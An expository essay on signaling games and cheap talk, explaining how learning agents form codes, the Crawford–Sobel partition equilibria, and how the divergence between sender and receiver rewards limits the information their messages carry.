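# How shared and conflicting incentives shape the information in learned messages

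## Signaling games and agents that learn to use them

A signaling game is a simple model of communication between two players. The sender knows something about the world and transmits a symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and has to act on it. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in 1969 to study how arbitrary signals could acquire a conventional meaning. Economists later studied versions in which the players want different things. Computer scientists now run the game with artificial agents, which start with meaningless symbols and adjust their behaviour according to reward. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on the languages such agents develop. It dates an upsurge in this research to 2016–2018, when the field took up reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from the rewards its actions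 bring.

When two learning agents aren't told what their symbols mean, whether reward alone makes the symbols informative presumably depends partly on how the sender's reward relates to the receiver's. A sender has a reason to settle on a clear code if it is rewarded when the receiver knows the truth, but not if it is rewarded for the receiver's mistakes. Most of the interesting cases lie between these two.

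### One round of the game

*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes a round in four steps. The sender observes the state of the world, which the receiver cannot see. The sender then chooses a message. The receiver observes the message and chooses an action. Both then collect payoffs that depend on the action $a$ and the state $s$, written $u_S(a,s)$ for the sender and $u_R(a,s)$ for the receiver. How far the players' interests agree depends on how these two functions compare.

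The smallest useful case has two equally likely states, A and B, two messages, x and y, and a receiver that guesses the state. Both agents earn 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With no channel the receiver can only guess blindly, and both earn 0.5 on average; with a working code both earn 1, so communication is worth exactly 0.5 to each, as Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates. The average reward for every combination of fixed rules is easy to write out:

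| Sender's rule | Receiver: x→A, y→B | Receiver: x→B, y→A | Receiver: always A | Receiver: always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→x, B→y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A→y, B→x | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two cells reach 1, one for each code, and nothing about the symbol x makes it a better name for A than for B. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, calls each of these perfect codes a signaling system. Two pairs of agents that learn separately may well end up with opposite codes. If someone then matches the sender from one pair with the receiver from the other, they will score 0, which is worse than blind guessing.

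Experiments with neural networks mostly use a larger version of this game, in which the sender observes an object and the receiver has to pick it out from a set of candidates. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes the same loop of message, choice and reward in this version, and the messages again gain meaning only over many repetitions.

### Cheap talk

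Messages in these games are cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) used the term for communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Costless means sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, which is why messages appear in neither payoff function above. Nonbinding means a message does not commit the sender to any later action. Nonverifiable means the receiver cannot check the message against the facts, so the sender can lie.

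Cheap talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but it can matter because the receiver's response to it does affect them. Farrell and Rabin (1996) build their account in *Cheap Talk* on this point. In their example, a firm, Rayco, must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the two equally likely. In the version where their interests align, Sally earns 2 in the demanding job if her ability is high, 1 in the undemanding job if it is low, and nothing in the wrong job. Rayco also gains only from a correct placement. Sally therefore has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her and place her accordingly. She could use any words Rayco understood, such as "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low.

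Farrell and Rabin then change one payoff, so that a low-ability Sally also earns 2 in the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors performance closely. Sally would now claim high ability whether or not she had it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim, relies on its prior belief, and gives her the undemanding job. This one change to the sender's payoffs removes all the information from the message, even though the vocabulary and channel stay the same.

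### Equilibrium and babbling

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In the table above, the sender chooses the row and the receiver chooses the column, so a cell is an equilibrium if no number in its row or column is higher. Both perfect codes are equilibria. If the sender always sends x and the receiver would decode x and y correctly, the combination is not an equilibrium, because the sender could raise the average reward from 0.5 to 1 by switching to the first row.

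Work on cheap talk mostly uses a stricter relative, perfect Bayesian equilibrium. As Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, defines it for these games, every message the sender uses must be a best choice given how the receiver responds, every response must be a best choice given what the receiver believes, and those beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from the sender's actual strategy. (Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.)

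When the sender always sends x and the receiver always guesses A, the payoff is only 0.5. This cell is still an equilibrium because every other payoff in its row and column is also 0.5. Game theorists call this kind of play babbling, which means the messages carry no information about the state and the receiver ignores them. A sender that picks its messages at random would do just as well here as one that always sends x.

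Babbling, in which the sender sends noise and the receiver ignores it, is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game. A sender whose messages are ignored gets the same payoff from all of them and so has no reason to stop sending noise, while a receiver learns nothing from noise and so has no reason to stop ignoring it. This is true whatever the players want, but their interests determine whether a better equilibrium also exists. When the two payoff functions are identical, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the state completely, Wolitzky notes, and when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as babbling.

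Farrell and Rabin find the babbling equilibrium absurd in the benign version of Sally's game, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead them. This is a good argument about people, but it doesn't apply to two freshly initialised programs, for which "my ability is high" has no usual meaning. Such agents can escape babbling only through the way they learn.

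### How reward can create a code

The simplest learning rule for the game can be described with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls labelled with messages, and the receiver has one urn for each message, containing balls labelled with actions. Each agent draws a ball from the relevant urn and does what the label says. Both then put their balls back, and add another of the same kind only if the guess was correct. A choice therefore becomes more likely in proportion to the reward it has earned.

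Suppose every urn starts with one ball of each kind, so the agents are babbling. In the first round the state is A, the sender happens to draw x, and the receiver happens to guess A. The sender's urn for A now holds two x balls and one y ball, and the receiver's urn for x holds two A balls and one B ball. State B has not yet come up, but if the sender sends x there, the receiver will now guess B with probability 1/3, while if it sends y, the probability is still 1/2. One lucky guess in state A has made y the better message for B, and further rewards will tend to widen the gap.

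In the two-state game, this process always ends in a perfect code. Hu and colleagues credit the proof to a 2009 paper by Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov. Babbling is an equilibrium of the game, but these learners do not stay there, so a list of equilibria is not enough to predict where a learning process will end up.

Shared interests do not guarantee a perfect code in larger games. Hu and colleagues proved that average success rises over time and converges, but that the agents settle on a flawed code with positive probability. With three states and three messages, for example, two states may share one message while the third state has two synonyms. The receiver then guesses correctly two times in three, and further play does not fix the code.

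### Q-learning, REINFORCE and exploration

Most experiments replace the urns with one of two standard methods. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates. For the sender, the entry $Q(s,m)$ estimates the payoff from sending message $m$ in state $s$; a receiver that learns the same way keeps an entry for each message and action. After each round the agent moves the entry it has just used a little towards the reward $r$ it received:

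$$Q(s,m) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,m) + \alpha\, r$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each reward moves the estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an estimate of 0.5 followed by a reward of 1 becomes 0.55. The full rule also adds an estimate of future reward, but in a signaling game the message does not affect which state comes next. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, confirmed in simulations that this term does not qualitatively change their results.

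A table cannot cope with states such as photographs, of which there are far too many to list. A neural network can take the photograph as input and produce a probability for each message, and REINFORCE is the usual way to train it. The agent draws a message from those probabilities, sees the reward, and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid s)$$

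Here $\pi_\theta(m \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to the message it sent, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that message more likely. The update therefore makes a message more likely in that state if its reward was above average, and less likely if its reward was below average.

If the sender transmitted a continuous vector, the receiver's errors could flow back through the channel and correct the sender directly. As Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, the two agents would then amount to one large network. Discrete symbols block that flow, so each agent can learn only from its own reward. This separation is essential for studying conflicting interests, because a sender that learns from the receiver's errors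 is being trained toward the receiver's goal.

Both methods need exploration, which means that an agent makes some random choices in order to discover better ones. A sender that only sends x cannot learn what y would achieve. Q-learners often choose messages with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,m)/\tau)$, where a lower temperature $\tau$ favours the best entry more strongly. If two messages have estimated values of 0.55 and 0.5, the sender picks the better one with a probability of about 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1 and over 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01. Calvano and colleagues also have the sender pick a message at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Experimenters using REINFORCE commonly add a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, as Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) did in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*.

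Exploration helps agents find a code, but it also makes the code's messages less reliable. If a sender with a perfect two-message code sends a random symbol 20% of the time, the receiver can be only 90% sure of the state after seeing a message. Calvano and colleagues show that a receiver that accounts for this noise will act more cautiously on messages, and that this effect can prevent learners from reaching full revelation even when both sides have identical incentives.

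### Two learners at once

In independent learning, the usual approach, both agents learn at the same time and each treats the other as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán shows that this assumption is exact when the partner's behaviour is frozen and false when the partner is still learning. For example, the sender may have a high estimate for sending x in state A because the receiver used to answer x with A. If the receiver has since changed its responses, that estimate is out of date. By the time the sender has corrected it and switched to y, the receiver's estimates are out of date too.

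Training the agents in turns can reduce how often each must adapt to changes in the other. The receiver stays fixed for some number of rounds while the sender learns, and then the sender stays fixed while the receiver learns. Each agent faces a stable problem during its turn, although the problem still changes from one turn to the next. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) compares this scheme with other methods.

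When interests coincide, the agents tend to settle on a code, because any accidental link between a state and a message benefits both, and both strengthen it. In the second version of Sally's game, the learning rules are the same, but the sender's reward works against any code that starts to form. If the firm begins to treat some message as a sign of high ability, low-ability Sally gains by sending it too, so the message loses its value as evidence and the firm learns to disregard it.

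### The gap between theory and early experiments

The early successes with deep networks came almost entirely from agents that shared a reward. In one experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, a sender network saw two photographs, one of them marked as the target, and emitted a single symbol. The receiver saw the same pair in random order and had to point to the target. The networks learned an effective code from success at the game alone. (It was a strange code. In a later replication, agents trained on photographs could communicate nearly as well about blobs of random noise, so the symbols were hardly words for "dog" or "car".)

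Selfish agents, trained only on their own reward, did much worse. Cao and colleagues found that selfish negotiators did not use a cheap-talk channel effectively, while prosocial ones, trained on the sum of both agents' rewards, did. Lazaridou and Baroni report that plain cheap talk similarly failed among self-interested agents in social dilemmas, games where individual gain conflicts with the common good. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) still described the machine-learning literature on competitive agents as having only negative results.

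This was more failure than theory would lead one to expect. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a sender with a moderate incentive to exaggerate can still send imprecise but informative messages in equilibrium. Cao and colleagues cited the same work to support their finding, since communication in that model does stop once interests diverge far enough. The failure alone doesn't show whether the negotiators' interests were too far apart for any informative equilibrium to exist, or whether one existed that two independent learners, each adapting to the other, failed to reach.

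## What cheap-talk theory predicts as interests diverge

To tell whether the selfish negotiators' interests were too far apart or the negotiators learned badly, we need to know how much information messages can carry in equilibrium at a given degree of conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) derives this for a sender who always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver. Economists call this game the Crawford–Sobel model, and most applications use one simple version of it.

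In that version the state $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees $s$ and sends a message, and the receiver answers with an action $a$, also between 0 and 1. Their payoffs are

$$u_R(a,s) = -(a-s)^2, \qquad u_S(a,s) = -(a-s-b)^2.$$

The receiver wants the action to equal the state, and the sender wants it to equal the state plus $b$. The bias $b$ measures the whole conflict between them. Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs, and a finance office decides how much to grant. If the project needs 0.50 and $b = 0.08$, the office wants to grant 0.50 and the head wants 0.58. Because the losses are squared, the head does not want an unlimited amount and would prefer a grant of 0.50 to one of 0.90. Low-ability Sally, by contrast, wanted the demanding job whatever the firm would have chosen for her.

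### Why full honesty fails

Suppose the head always reports the true need and the office grants whatever the report states. A head who needs 0.50 can then report 0.58 and get exactly the grant they prefer. If the office learns to subtract 0.08 from every report, the head can report 0.66. No code prevents this, because a head who needs 0.50 can send, without penalty, any message that would convince the office that the need is 0.58.

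The argument works for any $b$ above 0, because on a continuous scale the sender can always imitate a state slightly higher than the true one. With $b = 0.001$, the lie gains the sender only a millionth of a point, but full revelation is still impossible because an equilibrium allows no profitable deviation, however small the gain.

### Deriving the intervals

Messages can still carry some information if they are coarse. Suppose two messages lead the receiver to take different actions. The sender is indifferent between these actions at some boundary state $t$. It prefers the lower action below $t$ and the higher one above $t$, so each action corresponds to its own block of neighbouring states.

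The two actions must also be at least $2b$ apart. The lower one is the receiver's best response to states below $t$, so it is at most $t$. At the boundary the sender wants $t+b$, so the lower action falls short by at least $b$. For the sender to be indifferent, the higher action must overshoot $t+b$ by the same amount, so it is at least $t+2b$. Since any two equilibrium actions must be this far apart, only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. Every equilibrium is a partition equilibrium, in which the sender reveals only which of a finite number of intervals contains the state. Wolitzky proves the same for a much wider class of payoffs.

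The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender's indifference at each boundary. When the receiver learns only that the state lies in a certain interval, its best action is the midpoint. Take a boundary between an interval of length $\ell_j$ and the next one up, of length $\ell_{j+1}$. The lower midpoint is $\ell_j/2$ below the boundary and the upper midpoint is $\ell_{j+1}/2$ above it. The sender's preferred action is $b$ above the boundary, so indifference requires

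$$\frac{\ell_j}{2} + b = \frac{\ell_{j+1}}{2} - b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \ell_{j+1} = \ell_j + 4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. The $N$ lengths must add up to 1, which gives

$$N\ell_1 + 2bN(N-1) = 1.$$

The first interval has a positive length only if $2bN(N-1) < 1$. That inequality sets the maximum number of intervals for any bias.

When $b = 0.08$, three intervals are possible because $2 \times 0.08 \times 3 \times 2 = 0.96$ is below 1, but four are not because they would give 1.92. The first interval has length $(1-0.96)/3$, or about 0.013, and each later one is 0.32 longer than the one before, so the other two lengths are about 0.333 and 0.653. The boundaries are at about 0.013 and 0.347, and the receiver's three actions are about 0.007, 0.180 and 0.673.

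The sender has no reason to lie about the interval, because it would like to exaggerate slightly and the few available messages allow only large exaggerations. In state 0.30, for example, the sender would like an action of 0.38. The honest message leads to an action of 0.180, which is 0.20 too low, while the message for the top interval would lead to 0.673, which is 0.29 too high.

### How quickly the ceiling falls

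*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculated the most informative equilibrium at four biases as a benchmark for language models. It measured information by normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about the state that the message removes, which runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. On a continuous scale, this measure requires dividing the states into bins, and the paper used 20. The last row, for babbling, follows from the same formulas.

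| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Shortest and longest interval | Normalised mutual information | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 and 0.263 | 0.53 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 and 0.490 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 and 0.653 | 0.22 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 and 0.740 | 0.18 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | the whole scale | 0 | 0.083 |

A disagreement of one hundredth of the scale already removes almost half of the information by this measure. The receiver's loss is less sensitive to coarse messages. At $b = 0.01$ it is still only about 4% of the babbling loss, because knowing the state to within a fifth of the scale is enough to choose a fairly good action.

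Vagueness hurts the sender too. Its average loss is always the receiver's average loss plus $b^2$. At $b = 0.12$, the sender's average loss is 0.050 in the best equilibrium, but it would be 0.014 if the receiver could learn the exact state. The sender would therefore gain by committing to honesty in advance, but cheap talk doesn't allow such a commitment, and once the sender knows the state it would rather exaggerate.

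Babbling becomes the only equilibrium once the bias $b$ reaches 1/4, because two intervals require $4b < 1$. At that bias, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.25. The receiver would choose 0 if it knew the state and 0.5 if it knew nothing, and these are equally far from 0.25. With any larger bias, even this sender would prefer that the receiver know nothing.

### Many equilibria at the same bias

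All of this describes the most informative equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to one, which is babbling. (Crawford and Sobel's original proof that partition equilibria exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected without changing the theorem.) At $b = 0.08$ there are three:

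| Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's actions | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.17, 0.67 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.007, 0.180, 0.673 | 0.026 |

The theory therefore sets an upper limit on information at each bias but doesn't predict a single outcome. With a bias of 0.08, two agents are in equilibrium if they babble or if they use two intervals. The best equilibrium has three intervals, but the extra one covers little more than 1% of the states, so an experimenter would struggle to distinguish it from the two-interval equilibrium. If the agents reliably use five intervals, at least one of them could do better by changing its strategy.

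There are also multiple equilibria because any symbol can stand for any interval, just as x could stand for A or B in the two-state game. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, distinguish this indeterminacy from indeterminacy in how states map to actions, which is the kind that matters for prediction. Swapping the symbols doesn't change how much information the messages carry, but going from three intervals to one removes all of it.

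### Arguments for the most informative equilibrium

Economists usually assume that players reach the equilibrium with the most intervals. The simplest reason is that both players prefer it before the sender sees the state. Wolitzky notes that with quadratic losses, both want to minimize the receiver's remaining uncertainty, whatever the bias.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this argument compelling, because senders in different states disagree about which equilibrium is best. At $b = 0.08$, a sender in state 0.42 wants an action of exactly 0.5, the action it gets from babbling. The objection also applies to table-based learners, because a Q-learning sender keeps separate estimates for each state and never compares equilibria by their average payoff over all states.

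Most standard ways of discarding implausible equilibria restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. They don't help here, because sending a message doesn't directly affect either player's payoff, so a babbling sender can use every message at random, and then none is unexpected. Joseph Farrell proposed a stronger test, in which the receiver must believe a new message if exactly the senders it describes would gain from sending it. This test is too strong, because when the uniform-quadratic game has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes.

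Chen and colleagues proposed a milder condition, No Incentive to Separate. An equilibrium satisfies it if a sender in the lowest state does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew the state. The intuition is that a receiver who expects senders to exaggerate has little reason to doubt one who reports the lowest state.

At $b = 0.08$, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.08. If it could prove its state, the receiver would choose 0, which misses by 0.08. Babbling fails the test because it gives an action of 0.5, which misses by more (0.42). The two-interval equilibrium gives 0.17, a miss of 0.09, and narrowly fails. The three-interval equilibrium gives 0.007, a miss of 0.073, and passes. In the uniform-quadratic game generally, a sender in state 0 wants to separate exactly when the first interval is longer than $4b$. This is also exactly when an equilibrium with one more interval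 exists, so only the equilibrium with the most intervals can pass.

Chen and colleagues give two formal justifications for expecting play to satisfy the condition. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes everything. In the other, lying slightly reduces the sender's utility. As these disturbances shrink to zero, the limiting equilibria all satisfy the condition, provided that senders in higher states never send lower messages. The version with a disutility from lying also requires the receiver to respond to higher messages with higher actions. If messages need not follow the order of the states, any equilibrium can survive in a finite version of the game with honest and naive players.

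These arguments depend on messages having a literal meaning, so that a message of 0.7 means that the state is 0.7. Messages have no such meaning to newly initialised agents, so the arguments give little reason to expect those agents to find the best equilibrium.

### Best-response dynamics

Gordon and colleagues reach the same equilibrium through a process closer to learning, in which each player repeatedly switches to the best response to the other's play in the previous period. They prove that, under conditions the uniform-quadratic game satisfies, this process converges to the most informative equilibrium from any starting point.

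Their worked case has $b = 0.05$ and three messages, low, middle and high. Suppose that every sender begins by sending the middle message, which the receiver answers with 0.5. Since senders in higher states are supposed to send higher messages, the receiver attributes the unused low message to state 0 and the unused high message to state 1, so its three actions are 0, 0.5 and 1. Senders in states below 0.2 now prefer the low message and those above 0.7 prefer the high one, so the babbling ends. The receiver responds with the new midpoints, 0.1, 0.45 and 0.85, which moves the boundaries to 0.225 and 0.6. Over further rounds, the boundaries converge to about 0.133 and 0.467, those of the three-interval equilibrium, which has the most intervals possible at this bias.

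The result depends on strong assumptions. Both players must know and keep to a common order of the messages, even when interpreting messages that nobody sends. There must be at least as many messages as the best equilibrium has intervals. The payoffs must also satisfy a regularity condition. This condition can fail outside the uniform-quadratic case, and then the end point may depend on the starting point.

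Babbling unravels because of the common order, which independent learners don't have. A pair of Q-learners doesn't treat any symbol as higher than another. They sometimes send unused symbols while exploring, but equally often from every state, so the receiver learns to answer those symbols with 0.5 as well and babbling survives. The urn learners in the two-state game escaped babbling because lucky guesses built up an accidental code, but the proof by Gordon and colleagues doesn't show that this would work when interests differ. That has to be settled by simulation, and Condorelli and Furlan (2024) ran one with two independent learners in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*.

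### What changes when the states are a finite list

An agent that learns from a table needs a finite list of states, which changes the prediction considerably because the sender can no longer exaggerate by any amount it likes, as it could on a continuous scale. Its smallest possible lie is to claim a neighbouring state, a distance $d$ away. If the receiver believes every message, an honest sender misses its preferred action by $b$, while a sender that claims the next state up misses by $d - b$, so honesty is at least as good whenever $b \le d/2$.

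Chen and colleagues give an example with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, in which full revelation is an equilibrium for any bias below 1/4. In Wolitzky's example, the states are 1/4 apart and the bias is 3/16, and full revelation fails because a sender in state 0 gains by claiming to be in state 1/4. The lie reduces the distance between the receiver's action and the sender's ideal action from 3/16 to 1/16. For any fixed bias, full revelation fails if the states are close enough together.

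In *A note on optimal cheap talk equilibria in a discrete state space*, Frug (2016) points out that some equilibria of the discrete game do not divide the states into separate blocks. He proves that the receiver's best equilibrium always does if the payoffs are concave and the sender is biased upward, so an experimenter can use a partition as the benchmark in that case. He also gives a simple way to find this equilibrium when the states are equally likely and the losses are quadratic.

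Condorelli and Furlan take this equilibrium as the benchmark for their simulations, which use six states, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Full revelation is the best equilibrium up to a bias of about 0.1, and above 0.3 babbling is the only one. One can find the equilibria in between by checking which groupings give no sender a reason to switch. At $b = 0.12$, for example, the sender can use one message for state 0, one for 0.2 and 0.4, and one for the top three states, which makes the receiver choose 0, 0.3 or 0.8. A sender in state 0 wants 0.12, and 0 is closer to that than 0.3 is. A sender in state 0.4 wants 0.52, and 0.3 is closer than 0.8. At $b = 0.15$ both of these senders are indifferent, and beyond that the grouping fails. The same check gives the whole range:

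| Bias $b$ | Most informative grouping | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | every state separate | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0 / 0.2, 0.4 / 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0, 0.2 / 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 / 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.25 |
| above 0.3 | all states together | 0 |

The continuous formula gives wrong predictions for this six-state game. At $b = 0.09$ it allows at most two intervals, but the game has an equilibrium in which the sender reveals all six states. An experimenter who relied on the formula would conclude that agents playing this equilibrium were communicating far more than equilibrium permits. At $b = 0.28$ the formula rules out any communication, but the six-state game still allows the sender to separate state 0 from the rest.

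The prior probability of each state also matters. In Wolitzky's four-state example, sending one message for the two lower states and another for the two upper states is an equilibrium only under some priors. If all four states are equally likely, a sender in state 1/4 prefers to send the message for the upper pair. If the higher state in each pair is much more likely than the lower one, both of the receiver's actions are higher, and the sender is willing to report the correct pair.

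### Predictions that an experiment can test

The most basic prediction is that the maximum information messages can carry in equilibrium falls as the bias $b$ rises. The information learners actually convey need not fall, since they could reach the most informative equilibrium at one bias and babble, conveying nothing, at a slightly lower one. This would be consistent with equilibrium theory but would contradict the arguments for selecting the most informative equilibrium. A fair test therefore compares the agents' behavior with all the equilibria available at each bias.

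The decline should also come in steps. In the continuous game, the maximum number of intervals drops from three to two at $b = 1/12$ and from two to one at $b = 1/4$. The amount of information doesn't jump at these points, because the interval that disappears has already shrunk to zero width. It does jump on a grid. With six states, the share of uncertainty that the best code removes falls from 1 to 0.56 as the bias passes 0.1, which should be easy to see in a simulation.

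Messages should pool neighbouring states, with the broadest groups at the top of the scale when the sender is biased upward. Mutual information alone can't test this, so an experimenter also has to check which states lead the receiver to the same action. At $b = 0.08$, the sender in the two-interval equilibrium uses one symbol for states below 0.34 and another for the rest. A code that used the first symbol for states between 0.10 and 0.44 instead would have the same mutual information, but it would pool the bottom tenth of the scale with the top. It is not an equilibrium, because the receiver would respond to the first symbol with 0.27 and to the second with about 0.62, and a sender in state 0, who wants 0.08, would switch to the first.

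In equilibrium, following a message cannot leave the receiver worse off on average than ignoring it, because the receiver's response is the best one given all the states in which the sender uses that message. If agents' messages do hurt the receiver on average, the agents are out of equilibrium. A message can still hurt the receiver in a particular state. With $b = 0.08$ and three intervals, a sender in state 0.55 truthfully reports the top interval, and the receiver takes action 0.673. Ignoring the message would have led the receiver to choose 0.5, which is closer to the true state, but the sender is better off with 0.673.

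Finally, the theory predicts that messages stop carrying information at a finite bias, well before the players' interests become opposed. In the continuous game, no cheap-talk equilibrium is informative at $b = 0.25$, even though both players still want higher actions in higher states and both would be better off on average if the receiver knew the state. When two learners' messages carry no information, learning has therefore failed only if the bias is below the threshold for their game.

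## Ways to set how far two agents' rewards diverge

The bias $b$ is only one way to control the conflict between two agents. An experimenter can shift one agent's target away from the other's, train each agent on a weighted sum of both rewards, or draw payoff tables at random and sort them by how similarly the two agents rank the outcomes. Each method gives a number that could be called the degree of alignment, but the numbers are on different scales. An intermediate value on any of these scales may allow full revelation in one game and only babbling in another.

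### Shifting the target

The Crawford–Sobel model uses the first method, a shift between the two agents' targets. Experiments with neural agents have used it on a circle, where the targets can be up to half a turn apart. A shift has a clear unit, the length of the action scale, and the interval formula gives the limit that the shift places on communication.

The effect of a bias depends on how far apart the states are. Calvano and colleagues note that a bias of less than half the distance between neighbouring states leaves incentives unchanged. A bias of 0.05 therefore makes no difference with six evenly spaced states but rules out full revelation with 101.

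Using a single number for the bias also means treating it as the same in every state. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), which applies cheap talk to electricity use, lets the bias vary. If the sender wants a more extreme action than the receiver at both ends of the scale, the bias changes sign somewhere in between, and there are equilibria with any finite number of messages and with infinitely many. If the bias has the same sign throughout, the number of messages is limited.

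Suppose the receiver wants $s$ and the sender wants $s + 1.2(s-0.5)$. They disagree by 0.6 at either end of the scale, not at all in the middle, and by 0.3 on average. If the bias were a constant 0.3, babbling would be the only equilibrium. With this varying bias, two messages that split the scale at 0.5 remove 75% of the receiver's babbling loss, and the equilibrium with infinitely many messages removes about 85%.

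### Mixing the rewards

Many games have no target to shift. When two agents divide a pool of items, for instance, an experimenter can change the conflict by changing whose reward each agent learns from. Cao and colleagues write the general mixture as

$$R = \alpha R_A + \beta R_B,$$

where $R_A$ is the agent's own reward and $R_B$ is its partner's. Its two usual settings are selfish, $(\alpha,\beta) = (1,0)$, and prosocial, $(1,1)$.

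They take the formula from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, where a single weight does the same job. If $w$ is the weight on the partner's reward and $1-w$ the weight on the agent's own, a selfish agent has $w = 0$, a fully prosocial one has $w = 0.5$, and a selfless one has $w = 1$. In general $w = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, so the setting $(1, 0.5)$, which looks halfway between selfish and prosocial, corresponds to $w = 1/3$ and not to 1/4. (In experiments with evolved robots, genetic relatedness plays a similar role.)

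Doubling both weights leaves an agent's preferences unchanged but can still affect learning. A Q-learner with doubled rewards and the same temperature chooses its best message more consistently, as if the temperature had been halved. Cao and colleagues kept rewards comparable by scaling them to between 0 and 1. They divided a selfish agent's reward by the value it would get from the whole pool, and the prosocial reward by the best joint value the pool could yield, so the two scores measure different things. Suppose agent A values two items at 8 and 2, and agent B values them at 2 and 8. If each agent takes its favourite, a selfish agent scores 0.8 and a prosocial one scores 1.

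Peysakhovich and Lerer used the weight to change which equilibrium learners reach in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt or forage. In one of their experiments, hunting together gave each player a reward of 2, foraging gave 1 whatever the other player did, and hunting alone gave less than 1. If the reward for hunting alone is −2, a selfish player should hunt only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above 3/4. For a prosocial player, the threshold is 3/8. They proved that increasing either player's weight widens the range of starting beliefs from which both players end up hunting. In their simulations, making one player prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

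Hunting together was already an equilibrium for selfish players, so the weight only made it easier to reach. In a signaling game, mixing rewards can also make an existing informative equilibrium easier to reach, or it can create informative equilibria that selfish agents did not have. If agents communicate only after an experimenter mixes their rewards, either effect could be the cause.

Babbling is an equilibrium at any weight. Garrido-Merchán points out that it remains an equilibrium even when experimenters add a bonus that rewards agents for the causal influence of their messages, as some have done, because no message can influence a receiver that ignores them all.

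### Converting a weight into a bias

In the Crawford–Sobel game, the weight $w$ converts exactly into a bias. The conversion below is an original calculation from the quadratic payoffs, not a result from the papers just discussed. Suppose each agent puts weight $w$ on the other's payoff and $1-w$ on its own. The sender then maximises

$$-(1-w)(a-s-b)^2 - w(a-s)^2 = -\big(a-s-(1-w)b\big)^2 - w(1-w)b^2.$$

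The last term doesn't depend on the action, so the sender behaves exactly as if its ideal action were $s + (1-w)b$. The same algebra gives the receiver an ideal action of $s + wb$. The gap that remains between them is

$$(1-w)b - wb = (1-2w)b.$$

The receiver now adds $wb$ to every action, but a constant addition doesn't affect what the sender is willing to reveal. The interval formula therefore applies with $(1-2w)b$ in place of $b$. (When $w$ is close to 0.5, the action scale has to extend a little above 1 for this to be exact.)

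If only the sender's reward is mixed, the receiver still wants $s$, and the gap is $(1-w)b$. With $b = 0.3$, the two cases compare as follows:

| Weight $w$ | Gap if both mix | Most intervals | Gap if only the sender mixes | Most intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.225 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no limit | 0.15 | 2 |

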